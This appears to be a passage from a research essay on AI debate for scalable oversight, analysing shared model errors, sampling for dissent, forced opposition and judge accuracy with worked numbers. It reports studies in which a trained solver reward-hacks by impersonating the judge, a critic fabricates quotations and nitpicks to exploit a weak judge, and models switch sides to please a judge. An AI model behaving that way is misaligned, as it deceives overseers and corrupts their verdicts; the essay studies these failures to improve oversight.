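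The rule works very well where a model is reliable. On the 750 familiar questions, one copy makes 15 errors. Two copies with the 80% judge make about six, nearly all from the judge's decisions on contested questions, and fewer than one agreed answer in 2,000 is false. But on the 150 misconceptions, more than 99% of the agreed answers are false, and the agreement looks the same. To know which kind of question it is dealing with, a developer needs a test set on subjects close to those users will ask about, with answers established in some other way.

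## Sampling until the copies disagree

In the 1,000-question example, two copies agree on 161 false answers, but on most of those questions, about one copy in twenty would have given the true answer. A developer could keep asking new copies until two disagree, then have those two debate, each defending its own answer. If no copy disagrees within a fixed number of samples, the developer accepts the shared answer.

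### Ways to make copies differ

Raising the temperature makes a model's less likely answers more common. The sampling program divides the model's score for each possible next word by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the answer is one word and there are two options, a temperature of T raises the odds between them to the power of 1/T. Suppose the copies in the example ran at a temperature of 1, with odds of 1 to 19 for the true answer on a misconception question. At a temperature of 2, those odds become 1 to √19, so the true answer appears in 19% of samples instead of 5%.

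The model has no more information than before, and it still ranks the false answer first. Its error rate on familiar questions also rises, from 2% to 12.5%. A single copy's accuracy over the whole set falls from 79% to 73%.

Rephrasing the question can change which answer the model ranks first, because a new wording may lead it to a fact it already knows but that the old wording didn't bring up. Rephrasing could therefore help even where every copy gives the same false answer to the original wording. The nearest evidence is discouraging. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, three copies of GPT-5.5 judged whether a text supported a claim, and an automated process rewrote their instructions based on their failures. For 49 of the 120 test items, the panel gave the wrong answer under every set of instructions. The best rewrite gained five or six points in each of two runs, though the first gain could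 have been luck, given how many rewrites the study tried. The process never reworded the claims themselves, which might have helped more.

A developer can also give each copy a persona, which adds an instruction but no knowledge. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, wrote 100 personas, ranging from a "meticulous analyst" to a Zen master who speaks in koans. For each of 23 mostly small open-weight models, they compared teams of three whose personas ranged from nearly identical to as different as possible. Teams with more varied personas did not disagree more often in their first answers. Personas also reduced accuracy, by between 4.2 and 7.3 percentage points on three benchmarks when the three personas were nearly identical, and by somewhat less when they were very different. Accuracy fell less for stronger models, so the drop may be small for current frontier models.

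Telling copies to be critical has a similar limitation. Even when some of the instructions were hostile, members of Qian's committees ended their debates on their initial choice in 92% to 97% of comparisons. A copy that voices doubts but still chooses the same option can't take the other side in a sincere debate.

Giving the copies different evidence does change what they know. In the lease example, one copy could read pages 1 to 150 and another pages 151 to 300. The first would find the clause on page 12 and answer yes, and the second would find the schedule on page 280 and answer no. They have identical weights, but each has what Young calls private knowledge. The GPT-5.5 panel lacked this because all its members read the same text. Their second-round arguments added little to the first, and the discussion mostly changed how much support they required before accepting a claim.

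Dividing the evidence can also create errors, because some conclusions depend on combining two passages that different copies have read. Nor can it correct a misconception that no available source contradicts. Ferreira and colleagues didn't test this approach, but they include differences in information and tools among the kinds of diversity that prompting can't produce.

### What more samples find

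On a misconception question, n samples all repeat the error with probability 0.95ⁿ. For ten samples this is 60%, so at least one sample is correct on 40% of these questions, or about 60 of 150. But ten samples also include at least one wrong answer on 18% of the familiar questions (1 − 0.98¹⁰), or about 137 of 750.

| Copies sampled | Contested misconceptions (of 150) | Contested familiar questions (of 750) | Contested toss-ups (of 100) | Shared errors accepted |
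|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 29 | 50 | 161 |
| 10 | 60 | 137 | 100 | 90 |
| 20 | 96 | 249 | 100 | 54 |
| 50 | 138 | 477 | 100 | 12 |

With fifty samples, 92% of the misconceptions reach the judge, but so do 64% of the familiar questions, which the model nearly always gets right. The judge has to decide 715 debates instead of 94.

Sampling at a higher temperature takes fewer copies but gives a worse mixture of contested questions. Ten copies at a temperature of 2 would contest 131 misconceptions and 553 familiar questions, while forty copies at a temperature of 1 would contest the same number of misconceptions and only 416 familiar questions.

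If q is zero, no number of samples will produce a true answer. A very small q is nearly as bad. If one copy in 1,000 got a question right, the developer would need 693 samples for an even chance of finding the right answer, and with that many samples practically every familiar question would be contested too. The lease question could be like this if the model always stops reading at page 12.

### How accurate the judge must be

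Going from two copies to ten adds about 204 contests. Without them, the developer would have accepted a true answer on 108 of these questions, all familiar, and a false answer on 46, all misconceptions. On the other 50, which are toss-ups, the accepted answer would have been true half the time. In total, 133 of the 204 answers would have been true, or 65%, so the extra contests do more good than harm only if the judge is right more than 65% of the time. That threshold is 76% for going from two copies to 50, and 81% for going from ten to 50.

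The next table shows how many of the 1,000 final answers are true.

| Judge's accuracy on contested questions | 2 copies | 10 copies | 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 793 | 761 | 631 |
| 70% | 811 | 821 | 774 |
| 80% | 821 | 851 | 845 |
| 90% | 830 | 880 | 917 |

For a judge who is right 80% of the time, the best number of copies is about 22, which gives 857 true answers. Beyond that, each extra sample leads the judge to reject more true answers than false ones.

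A single accuracy figure may make the remedy look worse than it is, because familiar questions are probably easier for the judge too. Excluding toss-ups, if a judge decides 95% of the familiar contests correctly, going from two copies to ten helps even if the judge is right on only 12% of the misconceptions. If the judge gets 60% of the familiar contests right, it would need to get 94% of the misconceptions right.

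Published accuracies fall on both sides of these thresholds. Jiang and colleagues' judges did no better than chance after standard debate, so adding contests for them would do harm. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people reached 70.1% accuracy after hearing two AI systems argue opposite positions, and language models playing particular people reached 78.5%. Either accuracy is high enough to justify ten copies, but only the second is high enough for 50. These studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

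The developer could also overturn the majority only when the judge is very confident in the dissenter after the debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports that highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable than others. This rule would protect many familiar answers but leave some misconceptions in place.

### Is the dissenting copy sincere?

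Suppose one copy in twenty gives the true answer to a misconception question. The developer didn't tell that copy what to argue, but chose it because it disagreed with the other nineteen, which the developer ignored. With enough samples, both answers will have a defender on every question where the model's answers vary. The result looks much like assigned debate, except that the developer assigns the roles by selecting copies instead of instructing them.

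A copy that disagrees is more useful when its reasoning supports its answer. A copy that read as far as page 280 can show the judge the schedule, but one that answered "no" by chance has no case ready. It would probably be a poor advocate, given what Carro and colleagues found about belief and persuasiveness.

Asking the copy again may not show whether it chose its answer by chance. In Qian's experiments, once an open-weight model had stated an option, the probability it gave that option stayed near its maximum and barely moved when another member pushed back. A copy that chose "no" by chance might therefore keep saying no only because it had already said it. A safer test is to give its reasoning, without the final answer, to fresh copies and see whether they reach the same conclusion.

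The test also has to be neutral. Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026), in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, asked Llama 3.1 8B for one reason its answer might be wrong, and then asked whether it wanted to change the answer. It changed all 127 answers, including the 66 that had been right. They note that this could be excessive deference or just a response to the prompt's format. They didn't run the opposite prompt, which would have helped tell the two apart.

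A good test of the dissents could make the remedy much more useful. If half of the correct dissents on misconceptions passed it but only a tenth of the mistaken ones on familiar questions did, ten samples would produce contests on about 34 misconceptions and 15 familiar questions. Even a judge who was right a third of the time would do more good than harm in those contests. But these pass rates are invented, and mistaken dissents could pass more often than correct ones, because a fresh copy may reject a sound argument against its own misconception.

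Selection can also mislead the judge, who may see one defender for each answer and assume that the model is evenly divided. In the example, ten samples split nine to one on about 174 questions, and the dissenting sample is right on only 28% of them. Telling the judge about the split is more honest and will protect many familiar answers, but on misconceptions it favors the false answer.

### Experiments with more varied groups

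The experiments closest to this remedy measure how accurate a group of models becomes after discussion. They show whether groups benefit from having more answers to discuss. None uses a weaker judge who hears opposing cases, so they don't give a judge accuracy to use in the tables above.

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers to each question from one model and picked five that included as many different answers as possible. Five copies of the model then started from those answers, discussed them for several rounds and voted. With this selection, the correct answer was among the starting five on 91% of questions for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, up from 79% with ordinary sampling. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the share rose from 74% to 90%.

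Final accuracy rose much less. The selected groups did better than a simple majority vote in eight of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, but the average gain was under one percentage point. The number of different answers at the start barely correlated with how much discussion helped (0.07 and 0.02).

Zhu and colleagues build on a theory that helps explain this, in which each copy keeps a count for every answer and adds to the counts as it sees what the others say. If a copy gives the true answer a 20% chance before a round of discussion, that chance is still 20% on average afterwards. Discussion can bring the copies into agreement, but it doesn't tend to move them toward the truth, so the outcome depends heavily on the starting answers. Zhu and colleagues prove that selecting varied answers helps, but the proof assumes that discussions with more distinct starting answers succeed at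 least as often as those with fewer. That assumption fails on the familiar questions, because when five copies agree on one of those, they are almost always right, and a second answer can only mislead them.

Ferreira and colleagues asked whether diversity helps more than drawing more samples. In over 5,500 runs, they compared each debate with a majority vote over the same number of answers, so three copies debating for three rounds were compared with nine copies answering once each. Averaged over four tasks, a single copy scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. Spreading the copies' temperatures between 0.5 and 1.0 made no detectable difference to the votes. Debate corrected about twice as many answers as it made wrong, but voting improved accuracy at least as much while processing less than a third as many tokens (words or pieces of words).

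Debate at first appeared to score 1.8 points lower than a vote with the same spread of temperatures. Ferreira and colleagues then found that some models had returned empty answers because the transcripts were too long for the space available. Rerunning those debates removed nearly all of the gap.

Hu and colleagues tested whether disagreement among samples shows which questions need a debate. They sampled three answers to each of 300 questions that require combining several facts, and measured the entropy of the votes, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of votes for each answer. The entropy is 0 if all three agree, 0.92 if they split two to one, and 1.58 if all three differ. Two copies then debated, and a third copy moderated and gave the verdict. The table shows how many times debate turned a wrong majority answer into a right one, or the reverse.

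| First three answers | Llama: corrected | Llama: spoiled | Ministral: corrected | Ministral: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 17 | 18 | 5 | 8 |
| Two against one | 14 | 17 | 8 | 16 |
| All different | 16 | 2 | 14 | 9 |

Debate did more good than harm only when all three answers differed. That can't happen on a question with two possible answers. The most the answers can split is two to one, and with that split, debate lost more correct answers than it gained for both models. Both models had about 8 billion parameters, and some of the counts are very small.

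The first row also shows that a search for disagreement misses errors that debate can correct. Llama gave the same answer three times on 127 questions and was wrong on 61 of them, and debate corrected 17 of those errors. A developer who held debates only where the samples differed would have missed all 17. Debating every unanimous answer would have been no better, since it would also have turned 18 correct answers into wrong ones. Unanimous wrong votes account for 17 of the 47 helpful debates, or 36%. The study's abstract puts the share at 66%, but that figure (31 of 47) includes the two-to-one splits.

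### Errors that every sample repeats

Researchers who use variation between samples to detect wrong answers have met the same limit. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) drew ten answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and computed the entropy over the groups. "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. Asked for the target of a cancer drug, a model might name one mutation on some runs and another on others, giving a high entropy. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a wrong answer had a higher entropy than a right one about 79% of the time, compared with 69% for a measure that ignored meaning.

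Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to arbitrary errors and said the method doesn't help when a model is systematically wrong. Tan and colleagues later tested it separately on errors that varied between samples and errors that appeared in all 15. Semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones 82% to 92% of the time when the errors varied, but only 36% to 54% of the time when they were consistent. Guessing would give 50%. An error repeated in every sample has an entropy of zero, so the method rates any right answer whose samples vary as more likely to be wrong.

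Sampling may turn up less disagreement when models reason, that is, work through a problem in writing before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using 74,944 samples from five benchmarks. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On questions with unlimited possible answers, the models produced only 43% to 65% as many different answers as they did with reasoning off. A developer who samples a reasoning model may therefore find fewer alternatives to put before the judge, and turning reasoning off would usually make the debaters weaker.

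Confidence doesn't reliably identify the right answer among the samples either. Althoubi tried weighting votes by various confidence signals in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none reliably beat a plain majority vote. In one case, answers with a higher probability were more likely to be right with reasoning off, but less likely to be right with reasoning on.

### Replacing one copy with a different model

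Pairing the model with a different one can produce disagreement without a long search. Suppose that in the 1,000-question example the second model is equally accurate and shares 100 of the first model's 150 misconceptions. It answers the other 50 questions as reliably as familiar ones, but has 50 misconceptions of its own on questions the first model answers reliably. Both models guess on the toss-ups. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.45, near the top of the range Chen measured for models from different families.

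These two models are both wrong on 117 questions and disagree on another 180. With a judge who is right 80% of the time, they reach 847 true answers, almost as many as ten copies, using two samples per question instead of up to ten and 117 fewer debates. With a 70% judge they reach 829, compared with 821 for ten copies. Debates between the two models help as long as the judge is right more than half the time, because two equally accurate models are each right in half of their disagreements, whereas a copy that disagrees with nine others is usually wrong.

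Experiments give this advantage some support. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, teams of different models overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of copies. But a vote among nine answers from the same mixture of models was about one point more accurate than a three-round debate among three of them. The benefit came from having different models answer, and discussion added nothing. Those votes had no judge, so debate might still help someone who can't assess the answers alone.

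A second model can help even without giving an answer of its own. Tan and colleagues passed one model's answers to another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For answers from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding a 70-billion-parameter Llama model raised the detection score for consistent errors from 0.83 to 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised it to 0.85. Training such a probe requires answers already marked right or wrong. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) avoids this requirement by measuring how low a probability the second model assigns to the first model's answer, which takes no repeated sampling. A developer could use either method to choose which agreed answers to reopen.

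Different companies' models still share some confident errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as each Claude model more often than chance would predict, though for the strongest of the three the difference wasn't statistically significant. The models gave these shared wrong answers consistently across samples. On one question, every model chose D while the answer key listed B, so some of the "errors" may be mistakes in the key. In the 1,000-question example, the 100 shared misconceptions still lead both models to the same false answer on about 90 questions, and neither model will argue against those answers unless told to.

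## Assigning one copy to argue against the shared belief

However many copies or models a developer samples, some false answers will have no sincere opponent. In the 1,000-question example, two copies agree on 161 false answers. The developer can still tell one of the copies to argue against those answers.

The protocol starts as before, by asking two copies the question directly. If their answers differ, each argues for its own. If they agree, a coin toss picks one copy to defend a different answer. On the lease question, both copies believe the answer is yes, so one argues for yes and the other has to argue for no, which gives the second copy a reason to read as far as page 280.

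The judge now hears opposing cases on every question, but on 906 of them one debater is defending something it doesn't believe. On 746 of those the shared belief is true, so that debater has to argue for something false. Irving and colleagues considered it an advantage that their rules force nobody to lie, and forced opposition gives up that advantage on three out of four questions.

### Choosing the opposing answer

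If a question has two possible answers, the second copy can only defend the one that both copies reject. If it has four, the second copy could defend any of three, and when the agreed answer is false, only one of those three is true. A copy assigned either of the other two can't help the judge find the truth, because both debaters are then wrong.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers already know the answers. Kenton and colleagues cut multiple-choice questions down to the correct answer and one random wrong one. For math word problems, they had a model write 32 solution programs and paired one that gave the known answer with one that didn't. For logic puzzles, they negated statements in the correct reasoning. One debater therefore always had the correct answer to defend, which a developer who doesn't know the answer can't arrange.

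Such a developer could pick an alternative at random, which finds the true one a third of the time. The model's second choice is probably a better guess, though a misconception may also distort how the model ranks the alternatives. Holding a separate debate against each alternative ensures that some copy defends the true answer, but if the agreed answer is true, it has to win all three debates. If it has a 95% chance in each, and the results are independent, it wins all three 86% of the time. The copy could instead argue only that the agreed answer is false, but that makes it a critic, and if it wins, the question is left unanswered.

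### When opposition does better than acceptance

Forced opposition changes nothing on contested questions, so only the agreed ones matter. Let s be the judge's accuracy on shared errors, and t its error rate on questions where both copies are right. Accepting every agreed answer gets a share E[q²] of all questions right. Debating them instead gets E[q²] × (1 − t) + E[(1 − q)²] × s right, which is an improvement only if

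E[(1 − q)²] × s > E[q²] × t.

In the 1,000-question example, 161s must exceed 746t, the same condition as for people who check agreed answers. A judge that is right on half of the shared errors corrects about 80 of them, so it must spoil at most 80 of the 746 correct agreed answers, which means being right on at least 89.2% of them.

The last column of the table applies the same counts to questions with four options, where the second copy defends a random alternative.

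| Judge's accuracy on shared errors, when one side is true | Accuracy needed on correctly agreed questions | The same, with a random alternative out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| 25% | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| 50% | 89.2% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 94.3% |
| 100% | 78.5% | 92.8% |

At the break-even point, the opposing copy wins as often with a falsehood as with the truth. If a developer trained the copy on these verdicts, half of its rewards would be for arguing for something false.

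These requirements are less steep than they look, because 720 of the 746 correctly agreed questions are familiar ones, which the judge is likely to find easy. Toss-ups have little effect on the balance, since the copies agree on 25 true answers and 25 false ones, and any judge better than a coin flip gains there. Without the toss-ups, a judge who is right on 95% of the familiar questions needs to be right on only 27% of the misconceptions to break even. A judge who is right on 90% of the familiar questions needs 53%. At 80%, even perfect judgment on the misconceptions wouldn't make up for the true answers the judge rejects.

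A developer who knew which subjects were familiar could accept the agreed answers on those subjects. On the other 250 questions, the copies agree on about 186 answers, of which 160 are false, so using nearly any judge would be better than accepting them all.

### Debates with assigned answers

Most debate experiments have assigned the debaters opposite answers on every question, whatever they believed. Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, hid a story from the judge and let two debaters quote from it. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help.

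Kenton and colleagues used the same reading task and noticed that, oddly, extra rounds of debate hadn't helped in the earlier results, and quotes alone had helped the judge more than quotes with arguments. The debaters seem to have helped mainly by finding the right passages rather than by refuting each other. That would be enough for the lease question, where a copy mostly needs to quote page 280. It's less encouraging for a misconception that no available text contradicts. In the DeepMind study, on tasks without a hidden text, judges somewhat weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than on their own.

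The study's open-debate results come closest to measuring s and t. The researchers sorted their assigned debates by whether the model's direct answer was right. When it was wrong, one debater defended the truth against the model's own belief, as forced opposition requires. In the corrected results, judges did much better on these questions than in open consultancy, where nobody opposed the false answer. When the direct answer was right, judges did somewhat worse than in open consultancy.

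Overall, the losses were at least as large as the gains. Judges in open consultancy were about equally convinced by right and wrong answers, so their accuracy approximates the accuracy of accepting whatever the model believes. They were more accurate than judges in open debate on reading tasks and about as accurate on the other tasks. This may be partly because the break-even condition is harder to meet when the model is more accurate. To break even, a judge who catches half of the model's errors has to be right on 94.4% of the questions the model answered correctly if the model's direct answers are right 90% of the time, but only 78.6% if they are right 70% of the time.

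These results concern one model's direct answer rather than agreement between two copies, and the debaters had not been trained to debate. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their models had been trained to be honest, which may have handicapped whichever debater had to lie. Such a handicap protects true answers when a copy is assigned to argue against them, but it might not last if developers trained the copies to win.

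Better opponents won't help if the judge can't make use of the flaws they point out. The researchers read 24 debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly. In 11 of the 12 about logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument. The other 12 came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common falsehoods. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the debater with the false answer had won by interpreting the question in a way that favored its answer.

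### Can a model argue well for what it disbelieves?

Kenton and colleagues found that debaters argue better for true answers, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* found that debaters are more convincing when they believe what they argue. When the copies share a false belief, the copy assigned to argue against it has the advantage of arguing for the true answer but not the advantage of believing it.

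The belief study used o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as debaters and the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. The questions were moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, such as whether a scientist should keep working on a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. The researchers measured what each model believed, then asked it which side it wanted to defend. They told it that its goal was to convince the judge, whom they described as likely to disagree with its belief. A model that put duty first, for example, might face a vindictive judge who sympathized with vigilantes.

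All four models often abandoned their own belief to argue for the side that the judge seemed to favor. They rarely switched when the researchers left out the description of the judge. The real judge didn't play the character described and had instructions to be objective. The two GPT models switched more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two when they expected to argue alone. A developer therefore can't learn what a copy believes by asking which side it would like to argue. The developer has to ask the copy directly what it believes first, before it knows anything about the judge.

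The models then debated each other in every pairing, arguing both sides of each question. The researchers summarized persuasiveness with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A debater with rating E₁ should beat one with rating E₂ with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

With a rating of 110.7 to Claude Sonnet 4's 12.9, o3 should win about 64% of their debates. The researchers also rated each model separately for arguing with and against its belief, and all four rated higher when they argued for what they believed. Consultants also won more often when they argued for the side they believed, whether they had chosen it or the protocol had assigned it.

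However, when GPT-5-chat compared arguments that one model had written for opposite sides of a question, it rated the ones that went against the model's belief higher in quality. Those arguments also contained more evidence, examples and attacks on the opponent. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt that this comparison applies to AI.

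A simpler explanation for the conflict is that the debate judge already agreed with the models. It usually chose the same side of a question whoever was arguing. If that explanation is right, a copy can argue well against its belief, but it will lose because the judge shares that belief, not because the copy is insincere.

Speaking order also matters. When debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six pairings. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between taking turns and writing simultaneously, so the effect of order may depend on the judge. Still, if the opposing copy always replied last, the judge could end up rejecting many true answers. Having both copies write at the same time avoids this risk.

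The belief study doesn't show what happens when copies share an error, because its questions had no correct answers and its debaters were different models. A direct test would start with questions on which nearly every copy gives the same false answer. For each question, a copy told to defend the truth and a copy that had reached the truth by itself could make their cases to the same judge. The difference between their win rates would show how much less often a copy wins when it argues for the truth because it was told to, rather than because it believes it.

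### When assigned debaters drift together

Two copies assigned opposite sides can still argue the same position. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers worried that models trained to be truthful would converge on one position and just word it differently, so they required each debater to argue consistently with a broader claim behind its assigned statement.

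One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic aviation in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it focused on exploratory research. A truthful copy assigned the false statement might admit that the market existed but emphasize the research, which would leave the judge little to decide. Under the requirement, the copy's case had to be consistent with the false general claim that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

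The same drift could weaken forced opposition. On the lease question, the opposing copy might accept the clause on page 12 and argue only that the shopkeeper must give notice before leaving. A similar requirement would make the copy deny that she has any right to leave, so it would have to look for something that overrides page 12. But when the shared belief is true, the requirement makes the copy argue for a larger falsehood.

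### How the judges did

The October 2026 experiments tested whether a debate could correct a judge's false belief. They covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, with ten pairs of true and false statements about each. A judge picked a statement, read a debate in which each side had three turns of up to 100 words, and picked again. The study included 507 people, about half of whom started with a false general belief about the topic.

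After a debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. After a consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be chance. When several people voted after the debate, with more confident people's votes counting for more, the group was right 65.3% of the time. Discussing the debate with each other did not improve people's accuracy.

People clearly learned from these debates, but they would be poor judges of agreed answers. If they were right on 57.6% of the 906 agreed questions, they would end up with 522 true answers, while accepting every agreed answer gives 746. A judge who is equally accurate on true and false agreed answers would have to be right more than 82.3% of the time, the share of agreed answers that are true, to improve on acceptance. Even people who put their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right only 75% of the time. The researchers deliberately chose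 obscure topics, though, and people would probably do better on familiar questions.

For some of the model judges, the researchers wrote a true or false general belief into the instructions. Giving a judge a false belief resembles the hardest case for forced opposition, in which the judge shares the copies' misconceptions. The next table applies the results to the 906 agreed questions, assuming the judge starts with the copies' belief on each one. For the last two judges, the accuracy with a true belief follows from the study's averages.

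| Judge | Accuracy after debate, starting from a false belief | Accuracy after debate, starting from a true belief | Change in true answers compared with acceptance | The same, if the judge decides without a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.1% | 93.4% | −36 | −43 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.6% | 99.5% | +5 | −75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.2% | 100% | +32 | −17 |

All three judges would do better with a debate than without one, and two would do better than always accepting the shared belief. But even Gemini 2.5 Pro would correct only a fifth of the shared errors. When the starting belief was false, the debates lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% and GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%, so their improvement came entirely from keeping more true answers.

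Real judges could do better than this, because the judges here were instructed to hold their beliefs unless the debate gave strong enough reasons to revise them, and some of their stubbornness may have come from following that instruction. Real judges could also do worse. Claude Opus 4.5 probably believed most of the true statements, so the debater defending the truth was arguing for something it believed, whereas a copy defending the truth on a shared error would be arguing against its own belief.

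### Training a permanent opponent

Training could make the opposing copy better at finding flaws, or just better at lying. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate itself, defending assigned answers to questions about stories the judge couldn't read. Judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning. Training a model to persuade judges without an opponent didn't improve their accuracy.

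*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* applies this approach to harder problems, without using correct answers in training. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts provide the reward.) One Gemini 2.5 Flash model plays both roles. As Alice, it solves a competition-style math problem, and as Bob, it criticizes the solution. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite then votes eight times on whether Alice's answer is correct. If a share r of the votes favors Alice, she gets a reward of r and Bob gets 1 − r. Bob doesn't have to defend another answer, but he is rewarded for defeating any solution, including one he would have given himself.

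Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all her solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic. With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding Bob closed about 45% of the gap between training without him and training on the correct answers.

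Assigning one copy, Bob, to argue against the shared belief made its arguments much less sincere. In one version of the prompt, Bob was instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticize only flaws that mattered. It often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did and nitpicked instead. Bob nitpicked in the same way when instructed to attack every solution. A copy rewarded for winning seems unlikely to keep following an instruction to concede when the other copy is right.

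Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When the researchers weakened the judge, he made up quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem. In early runs without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Such a judge would correct nearly every shared error but also reject nearly every true answer. Limits of up to 150 words restored the balance but left Bob less room to explain subtle mistakes. According to the study, Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained debaters on mathematics, and the debaters acting as critics exploited the judge with spurious objections even as the solutions became more accurate.

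In a separate test, the researchers used the correct answers to decide Bob's rewards. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for doing so, but made slow progress when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Early experiments that allowed draws did no better than training without a critic, which is weak evidence against scoring an agreement as a draw.

Forced opposition during training can therefore keep a judge useful for longer. But the study reports accuracy over all problems, which doesn't show whether Bob ever exposed an error that he would have made himself.

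### Should the judge know what both copies believe?

When both copies believe an answer, their agreement is evidence for it. In the 1,000-question example, the odds that an agreed answer is true are 4.64 to 1. A judge who doesn't know this will start by treating the two sides as equally likely to be right, and will be too easily persuaded by the opposing copy.

Suppose a judge that starts from even odds is right 80% of the time. The strength of the evidence follows a normal distribution, so some debates leave the judge nearly certain and others leave it undecided. If the judge doesn't know that the copies agreed, it gets 725 of the 906 agreed questions right, which is worse than accepting every agreed answer. If it starts from odds of 4.64 to 1 in favor of the agreed answer and weighs the debate correctly, it sides with the opposing copy only when that copy's case is strong. It then keeps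 96% of the true answers and corrects 47% of the false ones, getting 792 right.

Adding 75 contested questions brings the total to 867, compared with 821 from accepting agreed answers and 851 from sampling ten copies. However, the judge in the ten-copy calculation did not consider how the copies had split. The 867 figure also optimistically assumes that the evidence is as clear on misconceptions as on familiar questions.

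Real judges may give agreement too much weight. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, the judge adopted almost every agreed answer. A judge that defers like this will accept the shared belief even when one copy is assigned to argue against it, so the debate only adds work.

People may also discount a case if they know somebody was told to make it. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people who sincerely disagreed with a group to people assigned to disagree. Sincere dissent led the group to more and better solutions, even when the appointed devil's advocate really held the assigned view. The experiment measured the group's ideas, not the accuracy of a verdict, so it's only indirect evidence about judges. But it suggests that a human judge who knows which copy is insincere will give that copy's case less thought.

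*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* recommends telling human judges that models are more convincing when they believe their case. A judge could use this advice only if they knew which copy was sincere, and would then give the other copy's arguments somewhat more weight. This would help in the 161 cases where the shared answer is wrong and hurt in the 746 where it is right.

It seems better not to tell the judge that the copies agree, and to account for the agreement afterwards. The judge gives a probability for each side, and the developer then multiplies the odds for the agreed answer by 4.64. If the judge gives the opposing answer 80%, the agreed answer is still slightly more likely after this adjustment. If the judge gives the opposing answer 90%, its adjusted probability is about 66%. The judge can know that the protocol sometimes assigns sides without knowing whether it did so in a particular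 debate.

This works only if the judge's probabilities are calibrated, and the people who were right 75% of the time at a confidence of 85 or more were overconfident. The multiplier also has to come from an audit of similar questions. On a subject where the model holds a misconception, multiplying by 4.64 would protect the errors that the debate should expose.

### What forced opposition restores

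Making one copy argue against the agreed answer fully restores only one of the premises behind the oversight guarantee, the incentive to expose a flaw. That copy wins by defeating the answer, so it gains nothing by staying silent about page 280.

The copy assigned to argue against the shared belief can find the flaw only when a harder search turns up something it had missed. Suppose this happens on half of the shared errors, and the judge sides with the truth in 80% of those cases and in none of the others. The judge then corrects 40% of the shared errors, but the debates are worthwhile only if it is also right on at least 91.4% of the questions the copies correctly agreed on.

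The remaining premises are that a false answer contains a flaw small enough to check, and that the judge can check it correctly. Assigning one copy to the other side makes neither premise more likely to hold, and it lets a mistaken judge do more damage. Agreement between sincere copies left completeness intact. Forced opposition makes soundness possible again, but it also gives every true answer an opponent who gains by defeating it.

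## Testing an agreed answer with a critic or with checks

A copy assigned to defend the opposing answer has to argue for something false whenever the agreed answer is true. A critic only has to look for faults in the answer or in the argument for it, and if it finds none, it can say so.

A critic can also believe a conclusion and sincerely point out a fault in the argument for it. On the lease question, the copy arguing for yes quotes the clause on page 12 and concludes that the shopkeeper may leave. A critic that also believes yes can still point out that this follows only if nothing else in the lease overrides page 12, and that the other copy cited one page out of 300. The judge can then ask for every passage that mentions the clause, which would probably turn up the schedule on page 280 without any copy having to argue for no.

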